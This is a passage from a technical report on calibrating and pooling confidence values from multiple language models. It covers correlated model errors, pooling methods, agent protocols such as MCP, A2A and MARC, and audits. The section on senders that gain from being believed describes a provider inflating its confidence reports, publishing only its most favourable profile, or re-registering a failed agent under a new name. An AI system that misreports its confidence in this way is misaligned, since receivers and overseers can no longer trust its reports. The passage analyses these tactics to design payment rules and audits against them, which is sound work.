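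The receiver also needs to know the prior. If the event has a prior of 0.8, two reports of 0.8 add no evidence, and the log-odds pool gives 0.8. If the prior is 0.2, the same two reports each multiply the odds by 16, and the pool gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98.

### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless one forecast has all the weight. In the third row of the table, for example, whenever the models agree, their average is 0.8, but they are right 94% of the time.

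The reason lies in how much a calibrated forecast varies. If a forecast $p$ is calibrated and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the covariance of $p$ and $y$ equals the variance of $p$. For an average $\bar p = w p_1 + (1-w)p_2$ of two calibrated forecasts,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar p, y) = w\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(p_2),$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar p, y) - w(1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1 - p_2).$$

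Whenever the forecasts differ, their average has too small a variance and stays too close to the middle. In the example, with independent evidence and equal weights, the variance is only 0.061, while the covariance is 0.09.

Ideally, a receiver would combine the evidence behind the forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that forecasters often reveal only their probabilities, and the best a receiver can then do is work out how often the event happens given that combination of reports. They also explain that averaging has worked well in practice because it makes forecasts more cautious, which helps if the originals are overconfident. A program that averages overconfident values could therefore produce a roughly calibrated result, and become underconfident once someone calibrates the models.

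One remedy is to fit a calibration map to the pooled value, as Ranjan and Gneiting do for the linear pool. Another is to average the log-odds and multiply the result by a factor $a$ fitted to past forecasts:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

For two reports of 0.8, $a = 1$ gives 0.8 and $a = 2$ gives 0.94, so a fitted factor between 1 and 2 can represent any intermediate degree of overlap. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online forum post, describes tests of this method by Satopää and colleagues. The method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and Ranjan and Gneiting's corrected average, even though the real forecasts did not fit its assumptions.

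### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models often make the same errors, so combining models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

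Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and size. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two models that both give the correct answer count as agreeing on an error when the key is wrong. Still, the result is no reason to expect better models to supply more independent evidence.

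Newer models also share mistakes and can be confident in them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Average confidence in the shared errors was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant, with only 12 shared errors.

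*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models in the panel could explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model.

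Two models with little in common can still choose the same wrong option if it is tempting enough to attract many models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's shared errors with a baseline calculated from the other models' wrong answers to the same questions, which helps to identify unusually similar pairs. For a receiver that pools answers, however, shared errors make agreement less informative whether they come from a tempting option or from similarity between the models.

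#### The effective number of models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

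When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for nine independent voters with the same accuracy. In the example with two reports of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.39 would lower the combined confidence from 0.94 to 0.87.

Even with access to the correct answers, the vote-weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. However, the test counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people chose it, and people disagreed a lot on many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. A separate test in which models judged which of two replies was better gave a similar result, 2.0 effective votes.

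#### Correlated forecasting errors

Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. By this measure, the errors of two calibrated models that report 0.8 or 0.2 from fully independent evidence would have a correlation of 0.64. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the three models had nearly the same evidence.

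Some pairs of models may also share fewer mistakes than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while several other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. It measured how far responses drifted, not whether answers were right, so it is only indirect evidence about shared mistakes. Still, it is a reason to measure the overlap for each pair instead of assuming it is the same for all of them.

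### A discount for overlapping evidence

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested log-odds pooling in debates between two models. The study used 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested six pairs on each of five benchmarks, 30 pairs in all. One benchmark had college-level exam questions, another had yes-or-no questions, and the other three asked models to detect hate speech or identify a writer's position on a topic.

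Their main method, confidence-gated fusion, works as follows:

1. Each model answers alone and receives a confidence value, either from its token probabilities or from a rating it gives itself.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, and may revise its own answer.
3. A calibration map corrects every confidence value.
4. A program keeps a model's revised answer only if its confidence, in log-odds, rose by more than a fitted amount. Otherwise it keeps the model's first answer.
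5. The program combines the two remaining confidence values.

Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the log-odds of the two models' confidence values. If the models agree, the combined confidence is $\sigma(\ell_1+\ell_2)$, which is the log-odds pool with a prior of 0.5. If they disagree, the program takes the more confident model's answer and gives it a confidence of $\sigma(|\ell_1-\ell_2|)$. For example, if one model gives an answer with confidence 0.9 and the other gives a different answer with confidence 0.6, the program returns the first answer with confidence 0.86.

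The combined values were overconfident, even though the program had calibrated each model's values first. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-odds by a discount $w$:

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \sigma\bigl(w(\ell_1+\ell_2)\bigr), \qquad c_{\text{disagree}} = \sigma\bigl(w\,|\ell_1-\ell_2|\bigr).$$

They fitted a separate $w$ for each of 120 combinations of model pair, method of obtaining confidence and version of the procedure. The best $w$ was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65. With $w = 0.65$, two models that each have confidence 0.8 in the same answer get a combined confidence of 0.86, about the same as in the "partial overlap" row of the earlier table.

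| Confidence-gated fusion | ECE, no discount | ECE, with discount | Brier score, no discount | Brier score, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| Self-reported | 0.112 | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.202 |

The discount nearly halved the ECE. It did not change which answers the program chose, and it barely changed their ranking by confidence.

However, the discount may correct for more than overlapping evidence. It has the same effect on the final value as temperature scaling, so it can compensate for anything that makes the combined values too high. For example, when there are more than two possible answers, two models that disagree can both be wrong, and the formula for disagreement does not allow for this. A single discount is also right only on average, because it is the same for two reports of 0.8 whether the models relied on the same fact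 or on different ones.

#### Calibration and discrimination after pooling

Pooling improved discrimination more clearly than calibration. Elahi and colleagues compared it with ordinary debate, for which they used the calibrated confidence of whichever model had done better on the validation data. Ordinary debate had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029 with token probabilities and 0.034 with self-reported confidence, both lower than for discounted fusion.

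Fusion was better than ordinary debate at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This was measured by removing the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. Fusion did better for 27 of the 30 pairs with token probabilities (median gain 8.4 percentage points) and for 28 with self-reported confidence (median gain 5.0 points). Its average Brier score was also lower, because its better ranking outweighed its worse calibration.

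The debate may have contributed little to these gains. Combining the models' first answers, without any debate, ranked answers nearly as well as the full method, with median differences of 0.08 points for token probabilities (not statistically significant) and 0.45 points for self-reported confidence. Using the gate without combining the two values did much worse, by 4.1 and 2.1 points respectively. These results support combining two models' values, but they only weakly support Elahi and colleagues' conclusion that both the gate and the combining step are needed.

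### Vote shares after models communicate

Evidence can also be counted twice when models share their confidence values. Suppose model A reports 0.8, and model B combines this with its own independent evidence and correctly reports 0.94. B's value already includes A's evidence, so the receiver should use 0.94. Adding A's report again would wrongly raise it to 0.98.

The same problem affects vote shares. If 16 of 20 models choose an answer independently, that is stronger evidence than if one model chose it and 15 others followed. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* studied this with 20 agents, created by giving four small open models five different prompts each. The agents either answered alone or communicated in one of four arrangements. In a debate, every agent read all the others' answers and revised its own. In a chain, each agent read the earlier agents' answers. In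 a hub, one agent read everyone else's answers, and in a tree, agents at each level read answers from the level below.

The study describes two ways in which the share of votes for the most popular answer can mislead:

- Diversity-induced underconfidence occurs when wrong answers are scattered. If 9 of 20 agents give one answer and the other 11 give 11 different answers, the vote share is only 45%, but the answer may be right far more often than that. This happened when agents answered school mathematics questions independently.
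- Communication-induced overconfidence occurs when agents influence one another towards the same wrong answer. The vote share is then higher than the answer's chance of being right. This happened when agents in a chain answered questions about common misconceptions.

Communication can change the meaning of a vote share without changing average accuracy much. In that chain, 32% of the agents that were right on their own became wrong, and 9% of those that were wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 percentage points, because far more agents had been wrong than right. Across all the benchmarks, the average correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.35 without communication. The study estimates that a chain raised this correlation by 0.18, a debate by 0.12 and the hub by 0.01. Giving two agents different prompts made almost no difference.

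#### Comparing a panel with its independent answers

The study's correction method, CAGE-CAL, represents the panel for each question as a graph with one node per agent. The links record which agents saw each other's answers and how often each pair had been right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The graph also groups agents that use the same model or prompt, give the same answer, or see the same messages.

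CAGE-CAL builds a second graph from a run in which the same agents answered the same question without communicating. A neural network converts each graph into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses both lists and the difference between them to estimate the probability that the panel's answer is right. The comparison is meant to show whether the agents agreed because they communicated.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
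|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.082 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with scaling and bins | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, an earlier trained method | 0.071 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

These figures are averages over the five benchmarks and five arrangements. Ordinary calibration maps removed most of the error in the vote share but could not improve its discrimination. CAGE-CAL improved both. When CAGE-CAL was trained on four arrangements and tested on the fifth, its ECE rose only to 0.066, while DiscoUQ-LLM's rose to 0.158. Choosing the arrangement with the highest CAGE-CAL confidence for each question gave 67.2% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed arrangement.

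Comparing the panel with independent answers added surprisingly little, raising the AUROC from 0.813 with only the graph of the actual panel to 0.819 with both graphs. Most of the improvement came from using detailed information about the agents and their past errors. Some may also come from recognising the kinds of question the panel usually gets wrong, because the classifier is given each question's benchmark and information about the content of the answers. The version with only the panel's graph may be the better choice for an operator, since it doesn't require running every agent a second time.

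### What pooling needs beyond a common scale

To pool calibrated values, a receiver also needs the prior and the rate at which the models are wrong together. Estimating that rate requires a record of the models' answers to the same tasks, as cross-calibration does. If the models may have communicated, the receiver also needs to know which of them saw the others' answers before reporting.

The record can be fairly small for one pair of models. In the example with two reports of 0.8, the receiver could look at 50 past questions on which the models agreed. It should find about 47 right answers if their evidence was independent and about 40 if it was the same. Chance would typically move these counts by only 2 or 3. Distinguishing partial overlap from either extreme would take more questions.

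The work of measuring the errors that models share grows faster than the work of calibrating them, because ten models form 45 pairs. Replacing one model means measuring the new model's overlap with the other nine. Pairwise results may also miss errors shared by three or more models. A receiver without these measurements can still use the linear pool as a cautious estimate when the models agree, but it should not treat their agreement as additional evidence.

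## What a message standard can specify and what a receiver must check

To correct or pool confidence values, a receiver needs to identify the event each value refers to, the model and method that produced it, and any other answers the sender had already read. A message standard can provide fields for this information and define the terms used in them, but it can't ensure that events a sender assigns a confidence of 0.9 occur nine times in ten.

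A message standard can set separate rules for the format, meaning and accuracy of confidence values. A format rule might require every value to be a number from 0 to 1, so that no program reads a 9 on a ten-point scale as 9%. A rule about meaning might define the number as the probability that a bug fix passes the project's tests. An accuracy rule would require about 90% of the fixes sent at 0.9 to pass. Software can check the format of each message on arrival, but a receiver can check accuracy only after it has the test results for many fixes.

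### Confidence fields in agent protocols

Many AI applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect a language model to outside tools, and a tool may itself run another model. In MCP's schema, the result of a tool call has fields for its content and for whether the call ended in an error, but none for confidence. The error flag covers problems such as a failed connection or a date in the wrong format, so a wrong answer can arrive unflagged. Content can also have an optional "priority" from 0 to 1, which describes how important the content is. A developer could mistake this number for confidence, but a false statement can have a priority of 0.9.

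One way a developer could add a confidence value to an MCP result is through an output schema, which describes the structure of a tool's results. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool that publishes an output schema must return results that conform to it, and the receiving software should check that they do. The schema could require a number called "confidence" between 0 and 1. Model B in the earlier example always reports 0.9, so every message from it would pass this check, even though B is right only 65% of the time.

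The same page advises tools to repeat structured results as ordinary text for older software. A receiving model might therefore read the raw 0.9 in the text even if a program had corrected the structured value to 0.65. To show the model only the corrected value, an operator would have to remove the raw number from both places.

Results also have a metadata field, where developers can add entries under their own prefix, such as "com.example/confidence". If every company did this separately, receivers would have to handle many names and definitions for similar numbers. The specification for a shared extension could instead define one name and one meaning, and MCP lets a server list the extensions it supports.

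An MCP result can include the server software's name and version, but these details are a poor basis for choosing a calibration map. The server reports them itself, the protocol does not verify them, and under the schema, receiving software should not change its behaviour because of them. They also describe the server rather than the model behind it, so a provider could replace the model without changing the version number.

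Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give a task to another. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of A2A messages and "artifacts", which are the outputs of tasks. Neither has a confidence field, but both have room for metadata and the identifiers of extensions. Each agent also publishes a card that describes its abilities. The card can list extensions, give settings for each one, and state whether other agents must understand the extension. An agent could publish its calibration profile in the card and attach a confidence value to each artifact. Cards can carry digital signatures, which let a receiver check who signed a card and whether anyone has altered it since, but a signature would not show that the calibration figures were accurate.

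*Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) proposes a protocol for carrying messages between agents that includes confidence scores. Chris Hood of the company Nomotic wrote it as an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and anyone can submit one. Under AGTP, an agent that requests information can set a minimum confidence between 0 and 1, and each result comes back with a confidence score. In one example, the minimum is 0.75 and the result has a score of 0.91. Summaries and plans also come with confidence scores.

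The draft's definitions of these requests do not specify which event the score refers to. A score of 0.9 for a summary could be the probability that every statement in it is true, or the probability that it covers the main points of the source. For a plan, it could be the probability that the steps will achieve the goal, or the probability that the agent will be able to carry them out. Two agents could therefore follow the draft exactly and send scores that a receiver should not compare.

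The minimum confidence creates another difficulty, because the sender applies it to its own raw values. Suppose a receiver wants answers that are right at least 80% of the time, and its calibration map for the sender is the one used earlier, with $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.7$. It has to work backwards through the map to find the raw value to request:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.7}{0.6}\right) \approx 0.97.$$

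If the receiver requests answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it will also receive some that are right only about 53% of the time. Raising the minimum to 0.97 means it won't receive answers below that value and can't use them to update the map.

### MARC

MARC is an Internet-Draft on how models and agents report uncertainty. Its author, who uses the name c4tz, published revision 02 in May 2026. MARC defines fields that MCP or another protocol could carry, but doesn't transmit messages itself. The main record describes a decision, such as whether to answer a question, search for evidence or refer the question to a person.

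c4tz (2026), in *MARC*, requires separate estimates before and after answering. The first, "pre_capability", is an estimate from 0 to 1 of whether the system can handle the request reliably with what it has available. The second, "post_answer_confidence", applies to a particular answer. A router could use the first to choose a model before paying for an answer, and a receiver could use the second to decide whether to accept the answer. c4tz partly bases the separation on work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models stick to an answer more when they can see that they have already given it.

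In one of the draft's examples, a user asks whether a tax deduction is allowed but doesn't name a country or tax year. The system's pre-answer estimate is 0.33. It identifies ambiguity as the main source of uncertainty and asks for the missing details. There is no post-answer confidence because the system hasn't answered yet. In another example, a system has a pre-answer estimate of 0.82, then answers and reports 0.79 for the answer. To estimate the probability that the answer is right, a receiver should use the 0.79 rather than the 0.82.

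Each record also puts confidence into one of three bands, "low", "medium" or "high", and a field called "confidence_target" identifies what the band describes. The target can be the answer, the suitability of answering directly, or the suitability of the chosen action. In the tax example, "low" means the system should not answer directly yet. Without the target, a receiver might take "low" to mean that asking for the country and the year was probably a mistake.

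However, the target does not fully define the event. c4tz describes post-answer confidence as the likelihood that an answer is "correct or acceptable for its intended use". A rough estimate of a building's height could be incorrect but still acceptable for a school quiz. A sender that counts such answers as successes will report higher values than one that doesn't, though both follow the draft.

#### Bands with local thresholds

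MARC lets each deployment set the boundaries between bands. The bands must not overlap, and any deployment that claims to conform must document its boundaries. c4tz warns receivers not to assume that "high" from another deployment has the same empirical meaning unless they know how that deployment calibrated it.

Suppose one deployment uses "high" for 0.7 and above, and another uses it for 0.9 and above. Both are calibrated, and their "high" answers are right 78% and 94% of the time, respectively. If a receiver gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 4 from a wrong one, then by accepting every "high" answer it loses an average of 0.1 points per answer from the first deployment and gains 0.7 from the second. In the draft's examples, answers at 0.77 and 0.79 count as "high", although this receiver should decline both.

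A receiver may get only the band, because c4tz recommends leaving the numbers out of MARC's shorter record for users and downstream systems unless the deployment has calibrated them for the type of task and tested how people react to them. Leaving them out makes sense for people, who may read too much into a figure such as 83%, but a program that compares confidence with its own threshold needs the number.

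The full record can include a "calibration_profile", an optional identifier of up to 128 characters. The receiver has to find the document it refers to, and MARC does not specify which measurements that document must contain. Conforming to MARC does not guarantee that a sender is accurate or calibrated, as c4tz states. For example, a sender could fill in every field correctly and still be right on only half of the answers it marks "high".

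#### Trust contexts

A MARC record is an assertion by its producer, so the draft defines four trust contexts for deployments to distinguish. A "local" record comes from the organisation that uses it, and a "delegated" record comes from a component working under the receiver's rules. A "cross-domain" record comes from another organisation. An "attested" record is tied to an authenticated sender or has similar evidence of its origin.

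These contexts can overlap, since a record from another company can also be attested. c4tz recommends that any record crossing between organisations be authenticated, protected from changes and tied to a particular request. This would prevent an attacker from reusing a "high" from one answer for another. But these checks show only that the named sender reported "high" for that answer.

MARC and AGTP are individual proposals published as Internet-Drafts, not IETF standards. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months unless its author replaces it. Revision 02 of MARC expires on 4 November 2026, and revision 09 of AGTP expires on 30 December 2026.

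### The IPCC's likelihood scale

MARC could have defined "high" for everyone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did this for the words in its reports. Its authors come from many countries and fields, and they use the same scale:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
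| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Readers did not always use these definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the phrases were meant to convey. The estimates differed a lot between people and were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, so "very likely" was read as less likely than defined and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought the estimates closer to the definitions. A larger study in 2014, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

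A program that receives "very likely" can always look up its range. A language model that reads the phrase may interpret it in its own way, as people do. Petridis and colleagues found that models and people attach different numbers to some expressions. A standard that uses words should therefore put the number in the message itself, not only in a document that defines the words.

Even when the IPCC's scale is applied correctly, its ranges are too wide for some decisions. "Likely" covers everything from 66% upwards, so a receiver with a threshold of 80% can't tell whether to act on it. Definitions can also change between versions. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Under the guidance for the next assessment, confidence became a judgment about the quality and agreement of the evidence, and authors were not to treat it as a probability.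 A program that still converted "high confidence" to 0.8 would have been wrong, and could have avoided the error only by checking the version of the scale.

The IPCC standardised what its phrases mean, but this does not show how often its "very likely" statements are right. Finding out requires comparing many of them with what happened, and some concern the end of the century. A receiver of code or factual answers can usually check them much sooner, so it can measure accuracy as well as agree on definitions.

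### A message with a calibration profile

A sender could give the receiver most of what it needs in a single message. In this invented example, a coding agent proposes a bug fix:

```json
{
  "answer": "Increase the retry limit in upload.py to 5",
  "confidence": 0.90,
  "event": "All existing project tests pass after the change",
  "elicitation_method": "Number written in reply, prompt version 4",
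  "corrected": true,
  "model_version": "example-coder-3.2, high reasoning effort",
  "answers_seen": [],
  "calibration_profile": {
    "task_distribution": "Bug fixes in Python web projects",
    "sample_size": 600,
    "answers_at_this_level": 150,
    "correct_at_this_level": 132,
    "date": "2026-08-15",
    "measured_by": "sender"
  }
}
```

Each field prevents a particular mistake:

| Field | Mistake it helps to prevent |
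|---|---|
| Event | Comparing the chance that tests pass with the chance that a fix is safe to install |
| Elicitation method | Using a map fitted on token probabilities for a number that the model wrote |
| Corrected | Applying a calibration map twice |
| Model version | Relying on the record of an older version or a different reasoning setting |
| Answers seen | Counting another model's evidence twice when pooling |
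| Task distribution | Relying on a record from easier or unrelated tasks |
| Sample size and counts | Treating 9 right out of 10 as equal to 900 out of 1,000 |
| Date | Missing changes to the service since the measurement |

The profile shows that 132 of 150 answers at this level were correct, or 88%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A receiver that requires 80% accuracy can accept the answer if its own tasks are similar. If it requires 90%, this sample is too small to determine whether it should accept. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,000 answers at this level.

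The list of answers seen is empty, so the agent claims to have worked independently. A2A already has a related field where a message can list other tasks it refers to for context. A receiver could use that list as a warning that two answers may share evidence. The list would not show how much one answer influenced the other, and an agent could leave an entry out.

Most of the profile stays the same from one answer to the next, so a sender could publish it once and include only an identifier in each message, as MARC allows. The published profile could give the number of right answers and total answers at each confidence level. In the earlier example, model C got 90 of 100 answers right at 0.95 and 40 of 100 right at 0.85, so a receiver that needs 80% accuracy can accept the answers at 0.95 and decline those at 0.85. The receiver could not make this decision from a single summary such as "ECE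 0.25".

Each published profile needs a fixed identifier, with a new one whenever the figures change. Otherwise, a receiver could fit its rules to one set of counts and later apply them to another. c4tz similarly recommends re-evaluating calibration after a substantial change to a deployment's model, search system, tools or safety policy. A provider could measure the new version before release and publish its profile on the day of release.

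A profile can't describe how well the sender performs on kinds of tasks it has never been tested on. The sender's record on Python web projects may be a poor guide to its work on a bank's accounting software. A profile also can't show how often the sender makes the same mistakes as the receiver's other models, so the receiver still needs a record of shared tasks, either its own or a gateway's.

### Senders that gain from being believed

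A provider may earn more when receivers accept its model's answers, which gives it a reason to report confidence values that are too high. It could do this without the model deliberately lying, by choosing the prompt or calibration map that produces the highest values. It could also test the model on several sets of tasks and publish only the most favorable profile.

Suppose a sender's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, which charges the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of

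$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24.$$

Reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of

$$0.6 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.33.$$

A provider that wants a low Brier score should therefore report 0.6. But suppose the receiver accepts only answers with a reported confidence of 0.8 or above, and pays 1 cent for each. The provider then earns nothing by reporting 0.6 and 1 cent by reporting 0.9, so it has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

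#### Adding a penalty

The receiver could keep paying for accepted answers and also charge the provider $k$ cents times the squared error. The cheapest false report that gets the answer accepted is 0.8, which raises the expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.28. This adds $0.04k$ cents to the provider's expected charge and earns it 1 cent, so the provider gains from the false report unless $k$ is at least 25.

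More generally, if the true probability $q$ is below the threshold $t$, the false report pays whenever

$$k\,(t-q)^2 < 1.$$

With $k = 100$, the provider would still gain by reporting 0.8 for any answer with a true probability between 0.7 and 0.8. A larger penalty narrows this range but never removes it, because an answer just below the threshold needs only a tiny exaggeration to reach it.

#### Paying according to the outcome

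A better arrangement makes the payment depend on whether the accepted answer was right. If the receiver pays 1 cent for an accepted right answer and charges 4 cents for an accepted wrong one, the provider expects $5q-4$ cents from an accepted answer, where $q$ is the probability that it is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose the provider 1 cent on average, so the provider has no reason to inflate its confidence to get that answer above the threshold. The provider gains from acceptance only when $q$ is above 0.8, which is also when the receiver gains.

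This gives the provider no reason to distinguish 0.85 from 0.99, since the receiver accepts both. Receivers with different thresholds supply that reason. Let a receiver with threshold $t$ pay $1-t$ for an accepted right answer and charge $t$ for an accepted wrong one. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a report of $c$ gets accepted by every receiver with a threshold up to $c$, and the average payment is

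$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = yc - \frac{c^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[y-(c-y)^2\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term in the brackets is the Brier loss, so the provider does best by reporting $c = q$. If $q$ is 0.6, it expects 0.18 from reporting 0.6 and 0.135 from reporting 0.9.

Paying by the Brier score alone would give the maximum payment to a provider that deliberately sent wrong answers with a confidence of 0. This formula pays nothing for such answers. It pays $q^2/2$ on average for an honest report, so the provider also gains by making its answers more accurate.

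These payments require the receiver to learn how accepted answers turned out. If it checks only a random 1 in 20 of them, it must make the payments and charges 20 times as large to keep the same incentives, so a charge of 4 cents would become 80 cents. For expensive mistakes, the charge could exceed what a small provider can pay, and the provider would then have less to lose from exaggerating than the formula assumes.

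### Auditing a sender

A receiver that can't change how it pays can still test what a sender claims. Suppose it checks 100 answers that a sender reported at 0.9, and 78 are right. If the 0.9 were accurate and the answers' errors were independent, it would expect 90, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3.$$

The result is 12 below the expected count, or four standard errors. An accurate sender would do this badly only about once in 3,000 audits, so the receiver can safely conclude that 0.9 is too high for these tasks.

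Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. If a sender that states 0.9 is right only 85% of the time, it will typically get 85 out of 100 answers right, which is less than two standard errors below the expected 90. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, an audit needs about 250 answers. The receiver could act on weaker evidence, but it would then fail more senders whose confidence is accurate. If it audits 200 senders whose 0.9 is accurate and fails any with 84 or fewer right out of 100, it will wrongly fail about eight of them.

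How a receiver chooses which answers to check can matter as much as how many it checks. If it checks only answers that look suspicious, even a calibrated sender will seem overconfident. It should draw them at random from ordinary work, after the sender has replied, so that the provider can't give extra computation to the answers that will be checked. It should decide beforehand how many to check, because a receiver that recalculates the sender's calibration after every answer and stops at the first bad result will fail far too many senders.

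A random sample can still miss exaggerated confidence on the tasks where errors do the most damage. Suppose a sender reports 0.9 on 90 low-stakes tasks and gets 86 right, then reports 0.9 on 10 high-stakes tasks and gets 4 right. It passes the audit because it got 90 out of 100 right overall. The receiver can catch this by auditing high-stakes tasks separately, since even 10 answers are enough to show that 4 right is far below the expected 9.

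An audit can fail even if the provider was honest, because the sender may have been calibrated on its published task distribution and the receiver's tasks may be harder. To check, the receiver can send new tasks that match the description in the profile. If the sender is calibrated on these, the mismatch between the tasks is the likely cause. If it isn't, the profile was wrong or the model has changed. In either case, the receiver should stop treating the sender's 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct on the receiver's own tasks.

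Audits also depend on knowing who the sender is. A provider whose agent fails could register it again under a new name and start with a clean record. MARGIN, the running correction described earlier, would be vulnerable to this because it accepts a new model's first confidence values unchanged. Authenticated identities make this harder if providers can't easily obtain new ones. A receiver can also give a new sender little weight until it has checked a minimum number of that sender's answers, although this delays the use of honest new senders.

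## The arguments for essential, advisory and temporary

Audits, calibration profiles and records of checked answers all take work, and the three positions on calibration differ on how much of it is necessary. They differ mainly on whether a receiver has any information besides the confidence value to judge an answer by, and on whether future models will still need to send confidence values.

### Essential

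The argument that calibration is essential runs as follows:

1. A receiving program compares the confidence value with a threshold, or puts it into a formula, without judging whether it is plausible.
2. If a sender's 0.9 really means 0.65, the program therefore makes the same mistake on every such answer, and the mistakes don't cancel out.
3. At the moment it acts, the program has no other evidence that would reveal the mistake.
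4. So a receiver should not act on a confidence value unless the sender is calibrated on the tasks in question.

Fan and colleagues, who built MASCAL, supply the first two premises. They point out that another model, unlike a person reading a report, consumes the value automatically, and that a miscalibrated value can systematically bias its behaviour. They therefore conclude that calibration is a prerequisite. In the pipelines they describe, one developer trains every model, so applying their claim to messages between companies requires a further inference. They do not state the third premise, and it doesn't quite hold in their own system, where each report also contains the reasons for the answer.

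Errors can also build up along a chain. Suppose a plan works only if three answers are all right, and each comes from a model like B in the earlier example, which reports 0.9 but is right 65% of the time. A program that multiplies the three reported values calculates a 73% chance that the plan will work. If the errors are independent, the actual chance is 27%.

The main objection is that a receiver can undo a known distortion, as Shi and colleagues proved for exchanges over several rounds. Once the receiver converts B's 0.9 to 0.65, B's miscalibration does no harm. On this view, the receiver needs the relation between the value and accuracy, which is simplest when the sender is calibrated.

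Defenders of the essential position can reply that new senders and new versions arrive without a known relation, and that one model's record is a poor guide to another's. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) scored two frontier models on the same 2,465 items from police crash reports and reported calibration slopes of 0.98 and 2.55. This slope should be 1 and plays the role of $a$ in Platt scaling. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 3 percentage points for both models, so the difference in slope would matter mainly to receivers that need precise values.

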